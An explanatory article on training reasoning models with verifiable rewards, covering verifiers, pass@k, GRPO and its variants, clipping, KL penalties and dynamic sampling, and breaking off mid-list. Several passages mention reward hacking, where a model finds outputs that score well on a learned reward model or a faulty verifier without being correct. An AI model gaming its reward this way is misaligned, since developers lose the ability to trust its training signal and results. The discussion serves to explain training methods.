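# Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for reasoning models: pass@k objectives, dynamic sampling and the limits of pass/fail signals

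## What is a verifiable reward, and how did it come to train reasoning models?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model produces several solutions to a problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and the training procedure makes solutions like those that passed more likely. Developers use RLVR mostly for mathematics and programming. It is closely associated with the rise of "reasoning models", which write out lengthy working before they answer.

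A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. It generates a response by sampling one token at a time from these probabilities, so two responses to the same prompt usually differ. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward and changes its behaviour to get more of it. In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, and here the language model is the policy. Papers write it as π(y|x), the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x.

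An *attempt*, which many papers call a rollout, is one complete response sampled from the model. It normally contains a *chain of thought*, which is the written intermediate reasoning, followed by a final answer. The *verifier* is the program that grades the attempt. The *base model* is the model before this reinforcement learning begins, already trained on a large amount of text.

The *pass rate*, p, is the probability that the verifier marks one attempt by the current model at a given problem as correct, so it changes as the model trains. If a pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0, the expected reward on a problem is p, and training to maximise expected reward raises the average pass rate. Most versions of this training subtract a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model, because a model trained on one kind of reward can lose other skills.

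### How a program checks an answer

The simplest verifier compares a final answer with a stored one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of adding up all the prime numbers below 20. The model works through the sum and puts its result in a box. A short pattern-matching rule extracts the 77 from the box, compares it with the stored answer and returns a reward of 1 because they match. Only the boxed answer affects the reward, so a muddled derivation that reaches 77 gets the same reward as a clean one. Formulas need a more careful check, since x(x + 1) and x² + x are equal but written differently. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra, among the tools for this kind of check.

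For code, the verifier runs the program. In Lambert's example, the model writes a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, and the function passes its unit tests (small checks with known results) if it returns 0 for input 0, 1 for input 1 and 55 for input 10. The reward is commonly 1 if every test passes and 0 if any fails, though some developers give partial credit for the share of tests passed. The tests have to run in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because nobody knows what a generated program will do.

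*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek made tests for 7,655 contest problems whose original tests were not public. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote programs that generated candidate test inputs. The team then discarded the tests on which known-correct submissions gave wrong outputs, and from the rest it selected those that exposed flaws in known-incorrect submissions. Passing these tests still doesn't prove a program correct, because they cover only some of its possible inputs.

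A formal proof checker gives a stronger guarantee than an answer matcher because it checks the whole argument, not only the last line. In a proof assistant such as Lean or Isabelle, the theorem and its proof are both code in a strict logical language, and the checker accepts the proof only if every step follows by the rules. It needs no stored answer, but a person or program must first translate the problem into the formal language. Proofs in ordinary prose have no equivalent checker, and DeepSeek left them out of its training problems because their correctness is hard to determine.

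Lambert's team first planned to call the method reinforcement learning with ground-truth rewards. They chose "verifiable" because it covers all of these cases, including tasks that may have no single correct answer to compare against. Many different programs can pass the same tests, for example, so the reward depends on a function that checks whether a given answer is acceptable.

### What the verifier replaces

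The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), takes its reward from a second neural network, the *reward model*. People, or sometimes another model, choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, and developers train the reward model to predict these choices. In the usual Bradley–Terry form, it gives each response a score r, and the predicted probability that a judge prefers A to B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly.

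This works on prompts whose answers no program could mark. Lambert's contrasting example is a request to explain opportunity cost in economics, where a good response has to be clear, accurate, complete and helpful, all of which are matters of degree. But the score only estimates what people would prefer, and under long training the language model tends to find responses that score well without being good, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

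DeepSeek used both kinds of reward, but for different tasks. It avoided neural reward models for reasoning problems, arguing that they are vulnerable to reward hacking during large-scale training and that retraining them takes a lot of compute. For helpfulness it trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses, and for harmlessness it trained another on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. In R1's final reinforcement-learning stage, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

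*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* concludes that a verifier removes reward-model error and leaves only one failure mode, where an attempt passes without being correct. This slightly understates the problem, since an answer matcher can also reject a correct answer in an unexpected format.

### One attempt or many: pass@k

A pass rate describes a single attempt. For a model that may try several times, researchers use *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so for one problem

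pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.05, all sixteen fail with probability 0.95^16, about 0.44, so pass@16 is about 56%.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, made the measure standard for code. They tested Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public Python code, on 164 hand-written programming problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. Three of their problems show how far pass rates can spread. Codex passed about 90% of the time when asked to add one to every number in a list, 17% when asked to sum the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.5% when asked to undo a simple scrambling of a string. The formula gives these values for the three problems and for the worked example:

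| Pass rate p | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.17 | 17% | 95% | over 99% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 56% | 99% |
| 0.005 | 0.5% | 8% | 39% |

In practice p is unknown, and putting an estimate of it into the formula gives a biased result. Chen and colleagues instead drew n = 200 attempts per problem, counted the c correct ones, and computed 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is the share of sets of k drawn from the n attempts that contain at least one correct attempt.

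The pass@k of a whole benchmark is the average over its problems, and it can't be calculated from the average pass rate. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. If every problem had had a pass rate of 0.288, a hundred attempts would have solved practically all of them. The shortfall means many problems had pass rates very close to zero. Pass@k at large k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts, is also called *coverage*. To benefit from high coverage, a user needs some way of picking out the attempt that worked.

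### History: from STaR to DeepSeek-R1

Language models were trained on their own correct answers before the term RLVR existed. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) prompted a 6-billion-parameter model with a few worked examples and had it write reasoning and an answer for each training question. They kept the responses that reached the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the cycle with the improved model. The final model scored 72.5% on a test of common-sense questions, compared with 73.0% for a model thirty times larger that had been trained to give answers directly.

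Zelikman and colleagues also noted that their filter approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and that it gives no training signal on problems the model fails. For those problems, they gave the model the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that leads to it, and then trained the model on that reasoning with the hint removed.

*DeepSeekMath* (February 2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that most later work uses. GRPO scores each attempt against other attempts at the same problem, so it does not need the extra network that the earlier standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains to predict rewards. Training with 64 sampled attempts per question brought a 7-billion-parameter model to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition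 problems. The rewards came from a learned reward model, so this was not yet RLVR in the strict sense, although the reward model had itself been trained on judgments made by a rule.

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, the first widely known reasoning model. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributes its performance to large-scale reinforcement learning on the chain of thought. On the 2024 AIME, a hard math competition for American high-school students, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI did not explain in that article how it computed the reward. Lambert counts o1 among the first successful uses of verifiable rewards, which is probably right, but he is writing from outside OpenAI.

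Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the name two months later in *Tülu 3*, a fully open recipe for training language models. They kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function that gives 10 points for a correct response and 0 otherwise. About half of their 29,946 training prompts came from GSM8K and MATH, and the rest were instructions with constraints that a program can check.

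The verifiable-reward stage produced modest gains at 8 billion parameters, raising GSM8K from 84.3% to 87.6% and MATH from 42.0% to 43.7%. At 70 billion, GSM8K stayed at 93.5%, where there was little room for improvement. Lambert and colleagues also tried adding a reward model's scores to the verifier's, but the results were noisier, so they left the scores out.

In January 2025 DeepSeek applied the method at scale with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first teaching it to imitate worked solutions. The reward gave equal weight to accuracy, checked by answer matching or test cases, and format, which required the model to put its reasoning between designated markers. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps.

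Over that run, average pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer among several attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%. Responses grew much longer, to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and began to include checks of earlier steps and changes of approach that nobody had written into the training data for this stage. The base model may have seen examples of both in pretraining. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that the pretraining text contained much mathematics and code, and that some of its web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models.

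R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. DeepSeek therefore built DeepSeek-R1, a model for general use, by adding supervised examples and preference-based rewards to the same core training. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on the same AIME test, barely above R1-Zero, so nearly all of the gain in competition mathematics came without those additions.

### Where the method stands in 2026

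RLVR is now common practice. Lambert's book lists 26 notable technical reports on reasoning models from 2025, and most of the entries mention a reinforcement-learning stage. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, reports that developers often fine-tune with RLVR methods, though nobody seems to have published a count.

Mathematics and code are still the main domains for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which covers training for science and engineering problems, also lists symbolic reasoning among the domains where the method has worked especially well. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) observes that almost all the headline results come from models with at least 1.5 billion parameters. It applies the method to a smaller model, with 0.8 billion parameters, and trains it to answer open-domain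 questions with a search tool, using a noisy text match to check the answers. The trained model clearly beat its untrained version on seven benchmarks.

Training with verifiable rewards is also expanding to agents, models that carry out long tasks by acting and observing the results, but their work is harder to check. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) describes tasks where the reward arrives only after dozens of actions and executing the work can take minutes, which is too slow for a training procedure that needs fresh attempts at every step. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, finds that the difficulty of verifying what an agent did is often a greater limit than the agent's capability.

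Large training pipelines now mix verifiers with learned rewards. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) uses exact matching for mathematical, logical and scientific problems with fixed answers, a sandbox for code, and trained reward models where a correct answer can take many forms. DeepSeek's later recipe in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) trains separate expert models for domains such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following, each with supervised examples and then GRPO, and merges them into one model. The paper describes reward models fitted to each domain's success criteria, so a recipe that uses GRPO does not necessarily compute rewards with a rule.

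The verifier's contribution is less settled than this history suggests. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) varied the training prompts and the source of the reward separately. Training on ordinary chat prompts with a reward model improved performance on mathematics and code nearly as much as RLVR on mathematics did. On open-ended tasks, the reward model was necessary, and training with a verifier plateaued regardless of the prompts. The runs were short, at 20 to 27 GPU-hours each, and used models that answered without extended reasoning. DeepSeek's objection to reward models was about reward hacking in large-scale training, which runs of this size hardly test.

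## How does a pass or a fail change what the model does next?

After the verifier marks an attempt, the training procedure uses the mark to slightly adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output probabilities. A pass makes the attempt's text more likely, and in most algorithms a fail makes it less likely. How strongly each attempt affects the weights depends on a number called its *advantage*. Common algorithms differ in how they compute the advantage and in how much they let the model change before it must generate new attempts.

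### The policy gradient

Write r(y) for the 0/1 reward of response y. The pass rate on a problem x is the total probability of all the responses that pass:

p = Σ π(y|x) r(y),

where the sum runs over every possible response. Training needs the gradient of p, written ∇p, which is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises p fastest. The verifier does not depend on the weights, so only the probabilities change:

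∇p = Σ r(y) ∇π(y|x).

No computer could add up this sum, because there are far too many possible responses. But the chain rule gives ∇π = π ∇log π, and substituting this produces

∇p = Σ π(y|x) r(y) ∇log π(y|x).

Each response now counts in proportion to its probability, so the sum is an average over the model's own responses. A small sample of attempts is enough to estimate it.

The term ∇log π(y|x) is the direction that makes the response y more likely. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm, and therefore the direction, is a sum with one term for each token. Lambert's textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning* treats the whole family of algorithms as variations on multiplying the direction that makes an action more likely by a score for how good the action was. The verifier doesn't have to be differentiated, so a program that returns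 only pass or fail is enough.

REINFORCE, an algorithm that Williams published in 1992, applies the formula directly. It samples some attempts, multiplies each one's direction by its reward and averages the results. With a 0/1 reward, failed attempts contribute nothing, so the update only pushes the model toward the correct ones. In *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) identify ignoring the failures and the estimate's high variance as weaknesses. The estimate is right on average, but with only a handful of attempts it can point far from the true gradient, because the direction for a long response mostly reflects its accidental wording.

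The standard remedy is to subtract a *baseline* b from every reward, so that an attempt's push is proportional to r − b. This leaves the expected update unchanged. The extra term is b times the average of ∇log π over the model's own responses, and that average is

Σ π ∇log π = Σ ∇π = ∇ Σ π = ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities of all responses add up to 1, so no change to the weights can make every response more likely. The argument holds as long as b does not depend on the attempt it is applied to.

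The reduction in variance is easiest to see if the directions for right and wrong attempts have about the same length. The typical squared size of a push is then proportional to the average of (r − b)². This average is p without a baseline and reaches its minimum, p(1 − p), when b = p. On a problem the model solves 90% of the time, that baseline cuts the average from 0.9 to 0.09. At a pass rate of 1%, the average falls only from 0.01 to 0.0099. Plain REINFORCE, which has no baseline, is noisiest on easy problems, where it pushes up nearly every attempt and those pushes have to cancel.

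### RLOO and GRPO: comparing attempts within a group

Nobody knows p exactly, so the trainer must estimate the baseline. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples several attempts at the same problem and uses the average reward of the other attempts as each one's baseline. Lambert explains that leaving out an attempt's own reward keeps the baseline independent of it, so the estimate stays unbiased.

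In *Back to Basics*, a paper on RLHF, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) brought RLOO to language models. They argued that language models mostly don't need PPO's tradeoff, which accepts some bias to reduce variance. That tradeoff makes sense for a system that starts from random behaviour, but a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step. In their experiments, a plain policy gradient beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, and RLOO did better than the other methods they tested.

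GRPO also compares attempts within a group, with two differences. It subtracts the mean of the whole group, including the attempt itself, and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

In a group of eight attempts with two correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The two positive advantages and the six negative ones sum to zero. If six attempts had been correct, each correct one would have received +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73, because the rarer outcome always gets the larger weight. If all eight had received the same reward, every advantage would be zero.

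The table gives the corresponding values for the other methods. D₊ is the average direction of the correct attempts, and D₋ is the average direction of the wrong ones. The values leave out clipping and division by length.

| Method | Advantage, correct | Advantage, wrong | Update from this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1 | 0 | 0.25 × D₊ |
| RLOO | +0.86 | −0.29 | 0.21 × (D₊ − D₋) |
| Mean subtracted, no division | +0.75 | −0.25 | 0.19 × (D₊ − D₋) |
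| GRPO | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 × (D₊ − D₋) |

The last three methods move the model in the same direction, away from its average failure and towards its average success, and differ only in how far they move it. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that this holds for any group that contains both passes and fails. It also shows that the length of GRPO's step equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is why 0.433 appears again in the bottom row.

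Subtracting the full group mean breaks the independence rule, but Bay and Yearick show that this only multiplies the RLOO advantage by (G − 1)/G, here 7/8, which a slightly higher learning rate offsets. Dividing by the standard deviation matters more because the standard deviation varies from problem to problem. No single learning rate can undo the division, and the update is no longer an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the pass rate. The division also changes how much weight each problem gets, which later sections discuss.

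Because of the division, the scale of the reward doesn't affect GRPO's advantages. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and two universities, gives −1 instead of 0 for a wrong answer, but the advantages in the example would still be +1.73 and −0.58.

### Reusing attempts: the importance ratio and clipping

The derivation assumes that the attempts come from the current model. But generating them is often the slowest part of training, so trainers generate a large batch and make several updates from it. *DAPO* sampled 16 attempts at each of 512 problems and made 16 updates before sampling again. After the first update, the model has changed, so the remaining attempts come from a slightly older version of it.

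GRPO inherits its correction for this from PPO. For each token it computes the *importance ratio* w, which is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. A token that the current model would produce more often counts for more. To stop the model from running too far on old data, PPO then clips. With A for the advantage and ε for the clipping range, usually 0.2, each token contributes the smaller of

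w × A and clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A,

where clip replaces a value outside the range by the nearest end of the range.

Suppose a token had probability 0.5 when the old model sampled it in a correct attempt. Once updates raise that probability past 0.6, where w = 1.2, the second expression stops growing and, as *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) notes, the token's reward gradient is zero. For a token in a wrong attempt, the gradient becomes zero once w falls below 0.8. Because all tokens share the same weights, updates from other tokens can still move a token's probability past the limit, and clipping does not bring it back.

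How much clipping matters depends on how many updates the trainer makes on each batch. *DeepSeekMath* made one update per batch, so the ratios were all 1 and clipping had no effect. Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping was active less than 5% of the time in their RLHF runs, and that removing it made no meaningful difference. Clipping does have a meaningful effect when the trainer makes 16 updates per batch.

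The ratio also affects updates inside the permitted range. *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) points out that among tokens with positive advantages, those whose probability has already risen get the largest weights, so they rise further and gain still more weight. Tokens that have fallen behind get small weights, even though the update is meant to raise them too.

Clipping also limits rare tokens more than common ones. *DAPO* gives the example of two tokens with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.9. With ε = 0.2, the first can rise to 0.012 before clipping takes effect. The limit for the second is 1.08, which is higher than any probability can be, so clipping never restrains it. A model can therefore easily become more certain of what it already does, but only slowly adopt something it rarely does. The paper's measurements fit this explanation, since the tokens that hit the upper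 limit had an average probability below 0.2.

The DAPO fix, *clip-higher*, sets the two ends of the range separately. The lower stays at 0.2, because loosening it would let training push the probabilities of some tokens so close to zero that the model stops producing them. The upper rises to 0.28, which moves the ceiling for the rare token only from 0.012 to 0.0128, but the difference compounds because the limit applies afresh to each new batch. If the token's probability rose by the full allowance every time, it would need about 22 batches to go from 0.01 to 0.5 under the old limit and about 16 under the new one.

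### The KL penalty, and why many recipes drop it

Clipping measures movement from the model that sampled the latest batch, so it doesn't limit how far the model can travel over a whole run. The KL penalty does. It subtracts a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current model and the frozen reference model, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. *DeepSeekMath* used a multiple of 0.04 and estimated the divergence at each token as

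ρ − log ρ − 1,

where ρ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the current model's. If the two agree, this is zero. If the current model has halved the token's probability, it is about 0.31.

According to Lambert, KL penalties have become less common with the move from RLHF to verifiable rewards, and many reasoning recipes turn them off entirely. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains why that seems safe. A reward model learns from responses that resemble the reference model's, so its scores become unreliable as the policy drifts away from them, whereas an answer matcher checks unfamiliar solutions just as well as familiar ones. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs. *DAPO* instead argues that a model learning to write long chains of thought has to move far from its starting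 point, so a penalty on distance works against the purpose of the training.

Both arguments look sound for a specialist model trained on problems with a reliable checker. Liu and colleagues' argument is weaker where the verifier makes mistakes, because the model can also drift towards answers the verifier wrongly accepts. Neither argument addresses the penalty's other purpose, which is to protect skills that the reward doesn't measure.

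### Dr. GRPO and the token-level loss

As published, GRPO averages first over the tokens in each attempt and then over the attempts. A wrong attempt from the example group has an advantage of −0.58 whatever its length, and that advantage is divided equally among its tokens. Each token in a 10,000-token failure therefore receives a tenth of the penalty that it would in a 1,000-token failure. Correct attempts are averaged in the same way, which favors the short ones because their tokens get the largest positive push.

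Liu and colleagues argue that this helps to explain why responses grow during training, which many people had interpreted as the model learning to think harder. Their variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), doesn't divide by length or by the standard deviation. This gives the third row of the table, with the token sum divided by a constant such as the maximum response length. Its advantages are the same as RLOO's, up to a constant factor.

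They compared the two on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, training on questions from the MATH dataset. Under both methods, responses lengthened as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept lengthening after the reward had largely stopped improving, while under Dr. GRPO they levelled off. On the test benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was similar. The length bias therefore accounts for part of the growth, apparently the less useful part, but longer reasoning also appeared without it. Liu and colleagues also found the same division by length in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, although PPO's published formula doesn't contain it.

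*DAPO* reports the same imbalance in long attempts, where the model was slow to learn from good solutions and slow to unlearn gibberish and repetition. Its *token-level loss* adds up the contributions of all tokens in the group and divides once by the total number of tokens, so every token in the group counts equally. Unlike in Dr. GRPO, the divisor still grows with the length of the group's attempts, so a problem that draws long responses has less weight per token than one that draws short responses.

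In DAPO's experiment, the change added only one point of accuracy, though the team credits it with steadier training. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that most reinforcement-learning libraries, including TRL, verl and slime, now use the change.

### CISPO and GSPO

Two later algorithms replace the clipping rule. They start from opposite complaints about it.

*MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes the first. GRPO was failing to produce long reasoning in the company's experiments, and the team traced the failure to clipping through controlled comparisons. Words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck" often mark the point where a solution changes course. The base model rarely wrote them, so the first update on a batch tended to raise their probability by a large factor. Clipping then excluded them from the rest of the batch's 16 updates. The team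 tried raising the upper limit, as in clip-higher, and found it less effective in their setting.

Their alternative, CISPO, puts a cap on the importance ratio and uses it only as a fixed weight. Each token contributes

min(w, cap) × A × log π(token),

and the training software treats the first factor as a constant when it computes the gradient. A token whose ratio has passed the cap therefore keeps pushing, at a limited strength, where PPO's rule would silence it. The weight introduces a small bias, which the team accepted. Training Qwen2.5-32B on DAPO's mathematics problems, they matched DAPO's AIME 2024 score in half as many steps.

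A developer's comparison in favour of its own algorithm is weak evidence, but others have since supported the result. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites a study by Khatri and colleagues, who found that CISPO had the best asymptotic performance among recent algorithms, meaning that it performed best once further training stopped helping. MiniMax was still using CISPO for its M2 models, according to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026).

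GSPO comes from Alibaba's Qwen team. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, object to computing ratios for single tokens at all. Importance weights correct for a mismatch by averaging over many samples, they argue, and at each position in a response there is only one. The ratios then add noise that builds up over long responses and can end in a collapse that no return to an earlier checkpoint repairs. Since the reward belongs to the whole response, they propose that the ratio should too. GSPO uses the geometric mean of the token ratios,

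s = (π_new(y|x) / π_old(y|x))^(1/|y|),

where |y| is the number of tokens, and either keeps or clips the entire response. In such a mean the ups and downs of single tokens largely cancel, so s stays very close to 1. The team clipped at 0.0003 below and 0.0004 above, where their tuned version of GRPO used 0.2 and 0.27.

The theoretical case for GSPO is weaker than its results. One weighted sample per position is noisy but can still be right on average, and GSPO's root means that s isn't a true importance weight either. But GSPO scored higher than GRPO for the same compute. The advantage was clearest for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks (experts). In a 48-layer Qwen3 model, about 10% of the experts active for a given response changed after each update, and the token ratios changed sharply with them. GSPO didn't need the workaround used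 with GRPO, which replayed the old choice of experts.

*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tests which part of GSPO improves training. Its experiments removed the response-level weights but kept the response-level clipping, and the learning curves mostly overlapped with those of full GSPO. The weights stay within a few ten-thousandths of 1, so removing them changes very little. GSPO's benefit seems to come from the clipping, which excludes some responses from the update.

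GSPO discards about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO and learns faster, which sharpens the disagreement with MiniMax, whose CISPO discards none and also learns faster. Both results could hold if which tokens are lost matters more than how many. PPO's rule tends to discard rare tokens whose probability is rising, and these may be the ones a model most needs to change its approach. GSPO drops common and rare tokens together, so it doesn't have that bias. None of these papers tests this explanation directly.

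### What one mark per attempt leaves out

All of these algorithms are limited by the reward. The verifier scores the attempt as a whole, so every token in it gets the same advantage. If a solution is correct for three pages and makes an error in the last line, training makes all three pages less likely. Training also reinforces a dead end when the solution recovers from it and reaches the right answer. *HISPO* (2026) makes this criticism of GSPO in particular, because GSPO applies one correction factor to the whole reasoning trace and can't distinguish its segments.

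Comparing attempts within the group partly corrects this problem. If all eight attempts in the example began with the same sentence, that sentence would receive two pushes of +1.73 and six of −0.58, which add up to zero (ignoring any division by length). A step that appears mostly in correct attempts gets a net push upwards. This credit for individual steps is only a statistical tendency over many attempts, and a step that appears in just one attempt gets the same push as the rest of that attempt.

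The second limit is on how much a mark can tell the model. If the pass rate p is already known, information theory gives the average information in one result as

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

The average information in a pass/fail mark peaks at 1 bit, when p = 0.5. At p = 0.25, as in the example, it is 0.81 bits, so the eight marks together carry at most 6.5 bits. At p = 0.01 it is about 0.08 bits. A pass on such a problem provides 6.6 bits, but 99 attempts in 100 fail, and each failure provides almost no information. The text of the attempts adds no outside information, because the model wrote it.

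Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* uses a round figure of 1 bit of information per episode, though that is the maximum. It concludes from this that low-rank adapters, small sets of added weights that take far fewer resources to train than the full model, are often enough for reinforcement learning because there is so little information to store.

Pretraining gives a signal at every token. For a rough sense of scale, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4 had about 3 bits of storage in its weights per training token. An attempt in the DAPO recipe could run to 20,480 tokens and received only one score. *bits per sample* adds that attempts take a lot of compute to generate and that, for most of training, each one also carries far less information than a sample in supervised learning.

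During DeepSeek's R1-Zero run, the verifier marked about 5.3 million attempts for correctness. Each mark carried at most one bit, for a total of about 670 kilobytes, yet the model's AIME score rose fivefold. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) treats this kind of mismatch as a puzzle. Part of the explanation is probably that this limit measures the amount of information and ignores how useful it is. Much of what a model learns in pretraining is the wording of particular texts, whereas a habit like checking a result before giving it may take very few bits to reinforce and can raise the pass rate on thousands of problems.

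## Why do problems that are always solved or always failed teach nothing, and what does dynamic sampling do?

GRPO and RLOO learn from the contrast between right and wrong attempts at the same problem. When all the attempts get the same reward, they form a *uniform group*, which many papers call a silent or zero-variance group. Such a group has no contrast, so it adds nothing to the update and wastes the compute used to generate it. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) calls this "signal loss". *Dynamic sampling* discards uniform groups and generates new groups until the training batch is full.

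### Why a uniform group gives no update

When all responses in a group get the same reward, every reward equals the group mean, so subtracting the mean leaves zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so GRPO's formula gives 0/0. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows standard implementations and sets the advantage to zero. Other implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, which also makes the advantage zero.

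If a model's true pass rate on a problem is 100%, zero is the correct update because the rate can't rise. If its true pass rate is 0%, it has plenty to learn, but its failed attempts give no hint of the right direction. Many uniform groups come from problems between these extremes. At a pass rate of 5%, a model fails all eight attempts about two-thirds of the time, and the missing update is then due to chance. Bay and Yearick also warn against treating a problem as unimportant because one group of attempts at it was uniform.

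The update is exactly zero only if the objective contains nothing but the reward. In the version of GRPO that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes, the KL penalty applies to every attempt, whatever its reward, so a group whose attempts all pass or all fail still pulls the model towards the reference model. Some trainers also add an entropy bonus, which encourages the model to spread its probability over more tokens. On hard problems, where most groups fail outright, these extra terms can make up much of the update.

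*IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 16 attempts at each of 256 problems per batch. On a set of hard problems, training with both terms became unstable and the model's entropy exploded. Excluding uniform groups from the two terms reduced the instability but didn't end it, so uniform groups were only part of the cause. Training was most stable with both terms removed.

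### How often it happens

If the attempts are independent, all G of them pass with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The probability of a uniform group is therefore

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

| Pass rate p | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | 10% | 1% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 66% | 44% | 4% |
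| 0.01 or 0.99 | 92% | 85% | 53% |

Doubling the group size from 8 to 16 more than halves the share of wasted groups at a pass rate of 0.1 but hardly changes it at 0.01. At a pass rate of exactly 0 or 1, no group size helps.

The waste over a training set depends on how its pass rates are spread. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, using published results from Llama-3.1-8B's 64 attempts at each problem. They estimated that 59% of groups would be uniform at G = 4, 44% at G = 8, 32% at G = 16 and 17% at G = 64. When they drew groups directly from the recorded attempts, 43% were uniform at G = 8 and 30% at G = 16, close to the formula's estimates.

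They describe the 11.2% of problems with either 0 or 64 passes as uniform at every group size, which is too strong. A problem with a 1% pass rate gets no passes in 64 attempts more than half the time, so Llama would probably solve some of the problems it never solved if it had more attempts.

In actual training runs, the problem is, if anything, worse. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) counted mixed groups, those with at least one pass and one fail, over the first 200 steps of training three Qwen3 base models with eight attempts per problem. Only 34% of groups were mixed for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and 44% to 49% for the two larger ones, so more than half of the attempts had no effect through the reward. The smallest model mostly produced groups of failures, while the larger models had a higher share of all-correct groups.

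*DAPO* shows the share of all-correct groups rising throughout training, and *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) reports the same tendency with stronger base models and longer schedules. A trainer that uses 512 problems per batch may learn from half of them or fewer. The average over the remaining groups is noisier, and if the trainer still divides by 512, the update is also smaller. The noise probably matters more, because optimizers such as AdamW, which DAPO uses, rescale each update according to the size of recent ones.

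### Dynamic sampling, step by step

In DAPO's version, one round of training goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of problems from the training set.
2. Generate 16 attempts at each problem with the current model.
3. Check every attempt with the verifier.
4. Discard the groups with 0 or 16 correct attempts and put the rest in a buffer.
5. If the buffer has too few groups for a full batch, go back to step 1 and draw more problems. The weights don't change in the meantime.
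6. Once the buffer is full, compute the advantages and update the model.

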